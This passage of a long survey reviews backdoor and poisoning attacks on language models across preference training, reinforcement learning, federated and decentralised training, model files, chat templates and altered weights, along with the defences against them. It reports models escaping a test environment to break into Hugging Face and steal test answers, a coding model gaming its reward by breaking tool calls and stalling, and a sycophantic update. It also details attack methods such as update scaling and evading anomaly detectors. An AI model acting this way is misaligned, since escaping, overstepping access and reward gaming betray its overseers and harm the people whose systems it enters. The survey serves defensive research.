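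With PPO, neither flipping 5% of the labels nor poisoning 2% of the refusals had much effect alone, but together they brought the backdoor back in the larger models. Even the combination failed on the smallest model. A plausible explanation is that PPO can reinforce only answers that the model generates. A corrupted reward model may give harmful answers high scores, but that has no effect if the model always refuses. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the model occasionally give harmful answers, which PPO can then reinforce.

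A developer who tested each attack separately would therefore underestimate the danger, which Sanderson and colleagues call the single-attacker illusion. The successful combinations used the same trigger at both stages, which suggests one attacker or several working together. In a test with different triggers, the attacks did not reinforce each other. The team scored Llama 3 8B's answers in that test with a clean reward model, which gave lower scores to more harmful answers. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With both triggers present, the DPO attack dominated.

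The order of the stages also mattered. When clean DPO followed poisoned fine-tuning, it suppressed the backdoor so well that PPO with a poisoned reward model could not revive it. But a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through PPO with the poisoned reward model.

These results look more hopeful than those of Hu and colleagues, whose pretraining backdoor survived clean post-training. The content of the clean data may explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues trained on preferences about harmful requests, which is where their backdoor acted, whereas the clean data used by Hu and colleagues was unrelated to the hidden command.

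### Poisoned problems with an untouched verifier

Sanderson and colleagues argue, without having run GRPO, that it is essentially robust to preference poisoning because no outside preference labels enter the training. They make an exception only for training on untrusted machines, the setting of *Hail to the Thief* (2025). But in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors through GRPO by poisoning the training problems, without altering the verifier.

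Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request so that the model tended to earn the reward only when it complied. The verifier checked only the solution to the problem. Safety training had made compliance rare, but the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the advantage formula gives rare successes the largest boost. If two of the eight answers complied and solved the problem, each got an advantage of +1.73, and the refusals became less likely.

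The team added 200 poisoned prompts to 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks. The table gives attack success rates for the maths runs.

| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
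| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models were hard to tell from clean ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.2 on safety after poisoned training and 33.5 after clean training, with benchmark accuracy of 65.0% and 64.7% respectively. Clean problems did not dilute the attack, since training this model on the 200 poisoned prompts alone gave a similar success rate of 66.5%. Souly and colleagues found a similar result in pretraining.

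Guo and colleagues compared this reinforcement learning backdoor with one from supervised fine-tuning, using 200 poisoned examples for each in Qwen2.5-3B. On harmful requests similar to the training data, the fine-tuning backdoor succeeded 78.8% of the time and the reinforcement learning one 68.9%. But on harmful agent tasks and malicious code, which the poison had not covered, the reinforcement learning backdoor succeeded 81.9% of the time and the fine-tuning one 38.9%. After two methods designed to counter backdoors were applied, the reinforcement learning backdoor still had success rates of 57.0% and 61.0%, compared with 28.5% and 23.5% for the fine-tuning one. Guo and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning changing the model's general policy, whereas fine-tuning teaches it particular pairs of prompts and answers.

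The attack also worked on a 1.5-billion-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. The attack success rate rose from 22.5% to 84.2%, and it was slightly higher when the reasoning was longer. The attack's main weakness is its trigger, a long set of instructions that a defender could look for more easily than a short phrase.

The two papers are compatible because they concern different inputs. GRPO has no preference labels for an attacker to flip, but it does need problems to train on, and developers often take these from public collections or the web. A verifier that judges every solution correctly can still reward other behavior that the attacker has tied to correct solutions.

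Clean preference training after the reinforcement learning might weaken such a backdoor, as it weakened the fine-tuning backdoors in Sanderson and colleagues' tests. The Apertus team trained its models in that order. This is only a guess, because the four defences that Guo and colleagues report do not include another round of preference training.

### Votes from ordinary users

All of these attackers could edit a training dataset. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with only an ordinary chat account, who can type prompts and vote answers up or down. This attacker can't write the answers that enter the training data, so must get the model to produce a falsehood and then upvote it. The team did this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. An even split works well because training has little to change if the model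 already gives the false answer every time, and the attacker has nothing to upvote if it never does.

The researchers simulated a service that retrains on its users' votes, mainly using Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. The training method, KTO, learns from votes on individual responses and doesn't need pairs of responses to compare. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were malicious. They then asked the updated model plain questions, without the random choice, as any other user might.

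In multiple-choice tests about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the test question. Another attack favoured code that doesn't check whether a website is genuine, and the model used this insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Its general knowledge scores barely changed. The number of malicious votes again mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious examples about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false headlines 73% of the time, up from 34% before any attack.

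The attack was much worse at making the model volunteer invented facts. Falsehoods appeared in open-ended answers only with heavy poisoning, and only 16% of the time even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious. With DPO in place of KTO, the rates were about 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but the multiple-choice figure is far lower. Votes seem most effective at increasing behaviour a model already shows fairly often, such as writing careless code, so insecure code is a more realistic worry than fictional animals.

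User votes have changed a major service's behaviour without any attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

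Other companies train on user interactions much sooner. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, updates the weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours. An attacker could see the result the same day and adjust. But each update uses billions of tokens of user interactions, far more than Hillel and colleagues tested.

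Attackers can target input filters that developers keep retraining on newly discovered attacks. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of such a filter's training data and made it block harmless requests or let harmful ones through.

### Limits on accounts and annotators

A service can cap the number of votes it uses from each account. With a cap of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to cast 200 malicious votes. The cap makes the attack slower and easier to notice, but it won't stop someone who can register accounts in bulk. It also discards feedback from the most active honest users.

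Another option is to combine people's preferences in a way that limits any one person's influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single labeller who misreports can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. The paper proposes estimating each labeller's preferences separately and taking the median. Suppose the labels from five people imply weights of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100 for politeness. The mean is 21.6, almost entirely because of one person, while the median is 2.

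Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method that gives labellers no reason to misreport can produce a result k times worse than the best one for a group of k labellers. The proof uses a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Their median method avoids the worst case only under extra assumptions, and even then it only approximately removes the incentive to misreport. It also needs enough labels from each person to estimate that person's preferences, which is more realistic for paid annotators than for people who occasionally vote on a chatbot's answers.

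Developers can vet paid annotators more closely by checking their identities, giving them questions with known answers and comparing their labels with other people's. But disagreement is weak evidence of malice, because honest preference data is already noisy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes this noise to hard tasks, scarce experts and systematic differences between annotators. An annotator who flipped labels only when the trigger was present would also pass almost every test question.

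Searching for a suspicious phrase may not help either. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used angry language in general as the trigger, and its backdoor also responded to angry wording that was not in the training data. Having several annotators label each pair would stop any one of them from deciding the outcome, but it multiplies the cost of labelling.

Some training methods tolerate a certain number of bad labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts DPO to withstand up to a set number of deliberate flips, whereas earlier robust methods for fixed preference datasets mostly assumed random errors. The developer still has to guess that number, and should guess high. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* describes how attackers can achieve the same effect on the reward model with fewer flips.

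### Checks between feedback and release

The most reliable defence against malicious votes is to keep all votes out of training and use them only to alert staff to possible problems. But training on feedback can improve a model. When Cursor trained on user interactions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A compromise is to hold feedback for a few days and screen it before use. The model may be updated in the meantime, though, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training is harder when the data comes from an older version.

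Developers can also test the model after each stage on prompts kept out of training. These tests help locate the stage where a problem began, but they have to continue through the last stage because later stages can strengthen a backdoor, as Hu and colleagues found. The tests also miss any backdoor whose trigger is not in the prompts.

Tests also miss behaviour that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but no launch test measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It has since said that it will block launches over such behaviour even when the numbers look good. Cursor runs automated tests before each release, but its five-hour release cycle leaves little time for this kind of judgement.

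Reward code deserves the same review as security software, because an error in it can teach the model bad behaviour even when all the data is clean. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward rule did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the rule. Both flaws were accidental, but someone with access to the reward code could introduce a similar one on purpose.

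Code review would not have caught Guo and colleagues' attack, because their verifier worked correctly. Reviewers would have had to read the problems, or samples of the complete answers that earned rewards. Reading the problems is a large job when programs generate them. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for the previous version, and found that creating tasks on this scale led to unexpected ways of gaming the reward. A developer could also use a safety classifier to check every answer and withhold the reward from harmful ones. That would break the link between compliance and reward, but it requires extra computation for each answer, and the classifier's mistakes would become part of the training signal.

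### Customer fine-tuning

Some AI companies let customers upload examples and fine-tune a private copy of a commercial model. Unlike malicious votes, this fine-tuning doesn't change the model for anyone else. The main danger is that customers will remove the safeguards from their copy and use it to cause harm.

Filtering the uploaded examples is not enough to prevent harmful fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight attacks whose datasets passed ordinary content filters. In one, the customer teaches the model a cipher, then sends harmful questions and receives answers in that cipher. The fine-tuned model can look safe in a standard test because the test questions are in plain English.

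Egler and colleagues asked a language-model agent to rate the risk of fine-tuning jobs from 0 to 10, giving it the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of harmful jobs at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 23.1% when it could only read the data and 19.4% when it could only run a standard safety benchmark.

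The false-alarm rate was measured on 100 audits of five harmless jobs, so 1% is a single false alarm. At a threshold with no false alarms, the agent with all its tools caught only 6.2% of the harmful jobs. A provider's own results will therefore probably differ considerably. Even at 1%, a company with 10,000 legitimate jobs a month would wrongly flag about 100, and its staff would have to review each one or turn the customer away. Providers can also mix safety examples into a customer's data and monitor the finished model in use, but both add to the cost of the service.

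OpenAI is withdrawing self-service fine-tuning, though it does not cite security as the reason. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The withdrawal shuts out both attackers and legitimate customers. Some of those customers will probably instead fine-tune open models on their own machines, where no provider checks the data.

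## Malicious updates in training shared between parties

An attacker who poisons data depends on someone else's training run to turn that data into weight changes. Some projects let participants do part of the training themselves and send in only the results. This keeps private data on its owners' machines or divides the computation among participants, but it also lets a malicious participant write changes to the model directly.

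In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to devices or organisations that hold private data. Each trains a copy on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained copy and the original. The server then combines the updates. A phone keyboard can learn to predict words this way without uploading what people type. Decentralised training pools machines that belong to different parties, usually to share the cost of a model none of them could train alone. Participants may send weight updates, run a few of the model's layers, or generate answers for reinforcement learning.

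### Averaging and the scaling attack

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the usual combining rule as

G_new = G + (η / n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m)

G is the joint model, u₁ to u_m are the updates from the m participants selected for the round, n is the total number of participants, and η sets how far the server moves G. When η = n/m, the server adds the average update to G.

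If nine honest participants send +1 for a single weight and an attacker sends −19, the average is (9 − 19) / 10 = −1, and the weight moves in the attacker's direction. The attacker chose −19 because an average of −1 needs a total of −10, and cancelling the honest updates takes another −9. Late in training, the attacker doesn't need to cancel the honest updates, because they point in different directions and largely cancel each other. An attacker who wants the joint model to become X can then send (n / η) × (X − G), which the server's division scales down to X − G.

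Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this attack, which they call model replacement, on an image classifier with 100 participants and a word predictor trained on the posts of about 80,000 Reddit users. The backdoors made the classifier label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds, and made the predictor finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word. One attacker, selected for one round, multiplied its update by 100. Accuracy on the backdoor task jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually as honest participants continued training, while accuracy on the main task did not change. Poisoned data alone did not have this effect in one round.

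Eight malicious participants were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy by attacking the word predictor repeatedly. To match this, data poisoning would need 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% of all participants (about 2,000) according to its results. By either figure, attackers who control only their training data would need at least 50 times as many participants as attackers who control the updates they submit.

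Both models were tiny by current standards, with at most 10 million weights. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes model replacement as less realistic in practical systems than a slower attack over many rounds. In the slower attack, however, honest training may erase a lone attacker's backdoor between rounds. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes making that less likely by targeting inputs so rare that honest participants' data hardly ever corrects the backdoor.

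### Robust aggregation

A server can replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme updates. The table applies five rules to the example above and to a case with no attacker. In the second case, eight participants send 0, and two send +5 because they write in a minority language that this weight helps to predict.

| Rule | How it works | Nine at +1, attacker at −19 | Eight at 0, two honest at +5 |
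|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds the updates and divides by their number | −1 | +1 |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | +1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the two highest and two lowest values, then averages | +1 | 0 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update closest to its neighbours | +1 | 0 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks updates above a size limit (here 2), then averages | +0.7 | +0.4 |

Krum measures closeness over all the weights together. If the server expects up to f attackers among n participants, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. Norm clipping also treats the update as a whole. The norm is the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries, and clipping scales all the entries down by the same factor.

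Clipping limits each attacker's influence but does not remove it. Four attackers who each sent −2 would still outweigh six honest participants who each sent +1, since (6 − 8) / 10 = −0.2. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attacker who plans for the limit. If the server allows a norm of M and the attacker intends to multiply the update by β, the attacker trains the backdoor so that the update's norm stays below M/β. The server then accepts the scaled update without clipping it.

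The last column of the table shows the cost of the stricter rules. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all discard what the two minority-language speakers contributed, and nothing in the numbers distinguishes those speakers from two attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this problem is built into federated learning, because its purpose is to learn from people whose data differs. A server that rejected every unusual update would defeat that purpose, and a server that accepts them gives attackers room to hide. Attackers can even train for inconspicuousness by minimising

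α × (error on normal and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (how unusual the update looks)

where a smaller α puts more weight on avoiding detection.

### Updates that the server cannot see

An update can reveal the data behind it, so privacy protection can prevent the server from inspecting updates. In the Reddit experiment, participants changed the word entries only for words in their own posts, so an unprotected update would have exposed their vocabulary. Gradient inversion can recover more of the data. Someone who holds an update starts with random data, computes the update it would produce, and adjusts the data until the two updates match.

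The main defence is secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number. One participant adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. If two participants with updates of +1 agree on 7, they send 8 and −6. Each message looks random, but the sum is still 2. Many systems also add noise for differential privacy, which limits what the finished model can reveal about one person.

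In the ten-participant example, the server would receive only the total, −10, under secure aggregation. Ten updates of −1 would give the same total. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual values, so a server can't apply them to a sum. Participants can clip their own updates before masking them, but a compromised device can skip this step unless it must supply a cryptographic proof of the update's size.

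Secure hardware may solve this problem if it can inspect updates without letting the operator read them. According to Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, Google already uses such hardware on its servers to look for new words typed on Gboard, its phone keyboard. The same kind of hardware could in principle run Krum or a median on private updates.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

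Honest participants can build a backdoor into a shared model if some of them use poisoned public data. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights across ten participants. When 10% of every participant's examples were poisoned, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%, even with a trigger as ordinary as the word "Firstly". When 2% were poisoned, it still exceeded 70%. However, the backdoor needed several participants with poisoned data. With the poison ratio held at 10%, the success rate was below 1% when one of the ten participants had poisoned data and above 60% when four did.

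In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Krum and FreqFed, a filter that looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. Both failed once poisoned updates were the majority and therefore looked normal. These results are better than the paper's abstract suggests, since it describes existing defences as fundamentally ineffective against this threat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, by contrast, found that an attacker could exploit Krum to make model replacement stronger. The findings probably differ because Zhao and colleagues gave all participants similar data and nobody in their tests was trying to evade the filter.

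Participants in such projects usually send low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of full updates. They freeze the original weights and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the change to a large weight matrix. At rank 4, they send about 33,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million.

The attack in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works because servers check the LoRA matrices A and B separately, although only their product affects the model. Suppose that A and B were single numbers and honest participants sent pairs such as (2, 0.5) and (−0.5, −2), which both multiply to 1. An attacker could send (2, −2). Each number matches one from an honest participant, but the product is −4. Dong and colleagues report that standard anomaly detectors missed their attack on several language models. A server could multiply the matrices before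 checking them, but it would then have to handle the full-sized update that LoRA was meant to avoid.

### Control of a few layers

Some decentralised systems split the model so that each participant holds a few consecutive layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that a participant in the middle can carry out a targeted attack despite seeing neither the training text nor the model's answers. They divided a Llama model with 1 billion weights into four parts and gave the attacker the second.

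Before the shared run, the attacker trained a backdoor into a private copy of the base model, changing only those layers, and recorded the difference. During the run, which trained the model on finance data, the attacker added a tenth of that difference every 25 steps. The trigger word cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 80% to 6%, while error on the finance data hardly changed. After further safety training, the attack still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker added the whole difference at the start, the same safety training erased the backdoor.

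The attacker has to know which layers to expect and what the base model is, and a run of this kind can't prevent the attacker from knowing the base model. An attacker who doesn't know the layers can prepare a version for each possible position. Robust aggregation doesn't help when only one participant holds a layer, because there are no other updates to compare with that participant's. Running several copies of each part would allow comparison but multiply the computation required.

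### Poisoned answers in decentralised GRPO

In decentralised reinforcement learning, participants can exchange text instead of weights. Each generates answers, shares them, and trains on the pooled answers after scoring them with a common reward rule. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a planted sentence in a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the reasoning around it.

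*Hail to the Thief* tested four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights each, one of them malicious. Each batch had 32 maths or programming problems with 12 answers per problem, and results were averaged over five runs. The paper then tested two defences. The first rejected any answer containing a token that was not among the shared model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The second used a separate model with 14 billion weights to judge whether each answer was correct and free of malicious content.

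| Planted behaviour | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | Nearly 100% of answers within about 40 training steps | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| "2 + 2 = 5" | About 90% success | Fails | Fails at first; models unlearn it after about 50 steps |
| Use of a code library that the attacker might own | Over 50% of programs | Prevents it | Prevents it |
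| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubles | Fails | Fails |

The token check missed the false sum because "5" was among the 50 most likely continuations. It missed the long answers because the model had written them; the attacker had generated 80 answers to each problem and picked the longest successful one. The judge accepted only about 75% of good honest solutions, so the group would discard the rest. Without step-by-step reasoning, it accepted 95% of good honest solutions, but also 86% of the answers with the planted phrase. None of the attackers tried to deceive the judge, so it may perform worse against attackers who do.

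An attacker with a very small share of the answers has little effect when every participant answers the same problems. But if participants choose their own problems, the attacker controls whole groups of answers and can include deliberate failures, which raise the advantage of the poisoned successes. In this setting, the false-sum attack worked almost as well with a much smaller share of malicious participants.

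A stricter defence is to verify how participants produced their answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system in which outside machines only generate answers, validators check the computation with a compact fingerprint, and separate machines update the weights. This check should catch answers an attacker wrote by hand. To stop attackers from generating many answers and submitting the most harmful, the system would also have to set the random numbers used in generation.

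### Who trains this way

The clearest large-scale use of federated learning is in phone keyboards. Google trains Gboard's language models this way with differential privacy, and *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes combining this training with synthetic data from larger models. Many people could contribute or receive a bad update, but a keyboard model that suggests the wrong word can do much less harm than an agent that runs commands.

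Open decentralised training is smaller but involves more capable models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models of the time. Their scale was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade. One such run, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines to train a model with 32 billion weights.

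*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretraining run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed to the 72-billion-weight model, with at most 20 in any round. A validator measured whether a sample of updates reduced the model's error, checked for participants who copied others' work, and chose which updates to include. The system then scaled the updates relative to their median norm, so no single large update could dominate the average. This scaling would weaken the −19 attack, but an update that improved ordinary predictions and also planted a backdoor could pass the error test.

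Outsiders can contribute little of the computing even when a training run is open to them. On one dashboard for a model with 8 billion weights, Pluralis, a company that hosts community training runs, supplied 92% of the computing and outside contributors 8%. Large AI companies also develop methods for training across distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes one for Google DeepMind. When one company owns all the data centres, an attacker has to break into one of them before sending a malicious update.

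## Tampered checkpoints and model files

An attacker who breaks into a company's data centre may be able to tamper with a model without influencing its training. The training program regularly saves checkpoints to shared storage, and anyone who can write to that storage can replace one. More people handle the finished checkpoint after training. Many developers publish theirs on a model hub, a website where people upload and download models; the largest is Hugging Face. Volunteers convert the published files into smaller versions for ordinary computers, and operators copy the original or one of these versions to their servers.

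A model file can be dangerous in three ways. Loading it may run an attacker's commands. It may load safely but contain weights or settings that somebody altered after training. Or it may be exactly what its maker released, but the maker is untrustworthy.

### Files that run commands

PyTorch, the most widely used training software, long saved models in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most of them supply a number or a piece of text, but some call a function from an installed library. Python needs these calls to rebuild complicated objects, and whoever wrote the file chooses the function. *DITTO* (2026), a paper about a scanner for these files, includes a harmless test file that runs an operating-system command and prints "Yippie!" when a program loads it. An attacker's command could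 instead open a connection to the attacker's server, and the model might still work normally.

Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Such counts include only what somebody has detected. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites press reports from 2025 about malicious models that used broken pickle files to evade detection. This can work because Python runs the instructions in a pickle file in order, so a malicious command near the start runs before Python reaches the damaged part. A scanner that needs an intact file may fail to analyze it.

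Hugging Face checks pickle files against lists of permitted and forbidden functions. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are never complete. Scanners may also fail to unpack a file the way the loading program does. *DITTO* presents seven malicious files that bypass existing scanners by putting a simple command inside an alternative PyTorch container and six compressed formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners, so users of other hubs have even less protection. That paper also identifies loading flaws in the machine-learning libraries Keras and Skops, so avoiding pickle is not enough.

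### Safetensors, custom code and chat templates

A safer approach is to use a format that contains no instructions, such as safetensors. A safetensors file begins with a short header that gives the name, dimensions, number type and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. Nothing in the file can call a function. For models that exist only as pickle files, *PickleBall* (2025) describes a more restrictive way of loading them.

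Besides weights, new model designs often come with their own Python code, which the user must agree to download and run. That code can do anything the user's account can do, even if the weights are in safetensors. It could also do subtler harm, such as making the model memorise private data during fine-tuning so that an attacker can extract it later.

Chat templates are another risk. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation in the format the model learned in training, with markers showing which text comes from the operator, the user and the model. The serving program runs it for every request. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

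Some template attacks exploit bugs in the serving program. In 2024 a security researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a template run arbitrary commands. infosecge describes a similar flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in the SGLang server. Patches fix such bugs, as they fix flaws in file parsers like Ollama's.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by adding fewer than ten lines to a chat template, without exploiting a bug or changing the model's weights. If the user's message contains a chosen phrase, the template inserts a hidden instruction before the operator's instructions. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template.

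The attack was tested on 18 models from seven families. Including "please answer precisely" in a question triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, accuracy differed from a clean model's by less than 2 percentage points on average. With another trigger, the models put the attacker's web address in about 90% of their answers when the address was visible, and in 81% when it was hidden in a comment that a browser wouldn't display.

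The same method worked on agents. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. The trigger was wording that appears at any checkout, so the attacker did not have to contact the victim. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models but only 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. That model often focused on the user's task or used up its token budget while reasoning, which Fogel and colleagues do not consider a safety feature.

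An input filter could catch the hidden instruction only if it checked the prompt after the template had formatted it. Hugging Face's scanners look for malicious code, so they passed the poisoned files, whose template contained only ordinary formatting commands. When the paper appeared, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, had committed to a fix.

Templates are at least readable, so a user can extract one from a download and compare it with the official version, although this would also flag the legitimate changes that many organisations make. Hubs may be better placed to check templates. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, so it looks feasible for a hub to review each template once and then concentrate on new ones.

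### Altered weights and adapters

People cannot inspect a model's weights by reading them, as they can with a template. An attacker who changes a downloaded model also controls the whole process, so they do not have to get past a crawler, and no clean post-training follows that might weaken the backdoor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a backdoor that took fewer than 100 examples and only 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The altered model had the same architecture as the original and ran on the same code.

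In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, demonstrated an attack that needed even fewer examples. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first fine-tuned a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when explicitly told not to. When that worked, she tried a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on any machine running that code. The attack took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

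Ten examples is far fewer than the 750 or more that *SilentCall* found necessary for a hidden tool call. One likely reason is that the training only had to strengthen an existing tendency, as with malicious votes for insecure code. But the article doesn't name the models or give a success rate, so the comparison is rough. The $100 also covers only making the model, and the attacker still has to persuade people to use it.

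*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a more selective backdoor. AISLE added it to five open models, using one LoRA adapter for each. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, the models inserted malicious code every time. They behaved normally on every other task in the tests, so a user who never worked on the kernel would have no reason to suspect anything.

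People also share adapters as separate downloads. *LoRA backdoor threat* (Hepburn, 2026) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that carefully checks a well-known base model, then adds a 35-megabyte adapter that leaks its data. Checking the base model does not catch this. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) backdoored a small model that detects prompt injections. The poisoned examples mentioned one numbered internet standard, but the backdoor responded to any such standard. Defenders might therefore find some backdoors without guessing the exact trigger.

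Attackers can tamper with a model without training it. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes Lazarus, an attack by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos. It repurposes neurons (the small calculating units in a model) that are rarely active in normal use. Papailiopoulos changed ten of them in an agent model with 8 billion weights and asked the agent to repair a server. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, it tried to download and run an outside script. An intruder with brief access to a checkpoint store could make a change this small without any training data.

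### Break-ins at model hubs and checkpoint stores

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset used a custom dataset loader and a template in a configuration file to run code on a machine that processes uploads. Model packages are risky for the same reasons. From the compromised machine, the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that one shared credential had full administrator rights. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions over four and a half days.

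The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

The intruder reached internal datasets and service credentials. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that an investigation can establish that no unauthorised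 package was published without establishing that the intruder was unable to publish one. The intruding models were also looking for test answers, so the incident is weak evidence about what would happen if a similar intruder tried to alter a popular model.

Attackers can also target the publishers' accounts. A stolen access token, which works like a password for software, may let an attacker upload files under the publisher's name. Hugging Face removed tokens belonging to whole organisations after unauthorised access to its application-hosting service in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

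There is little public evidence of tampering inside AI companies' own checkpoint stores. Banerjee points out that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

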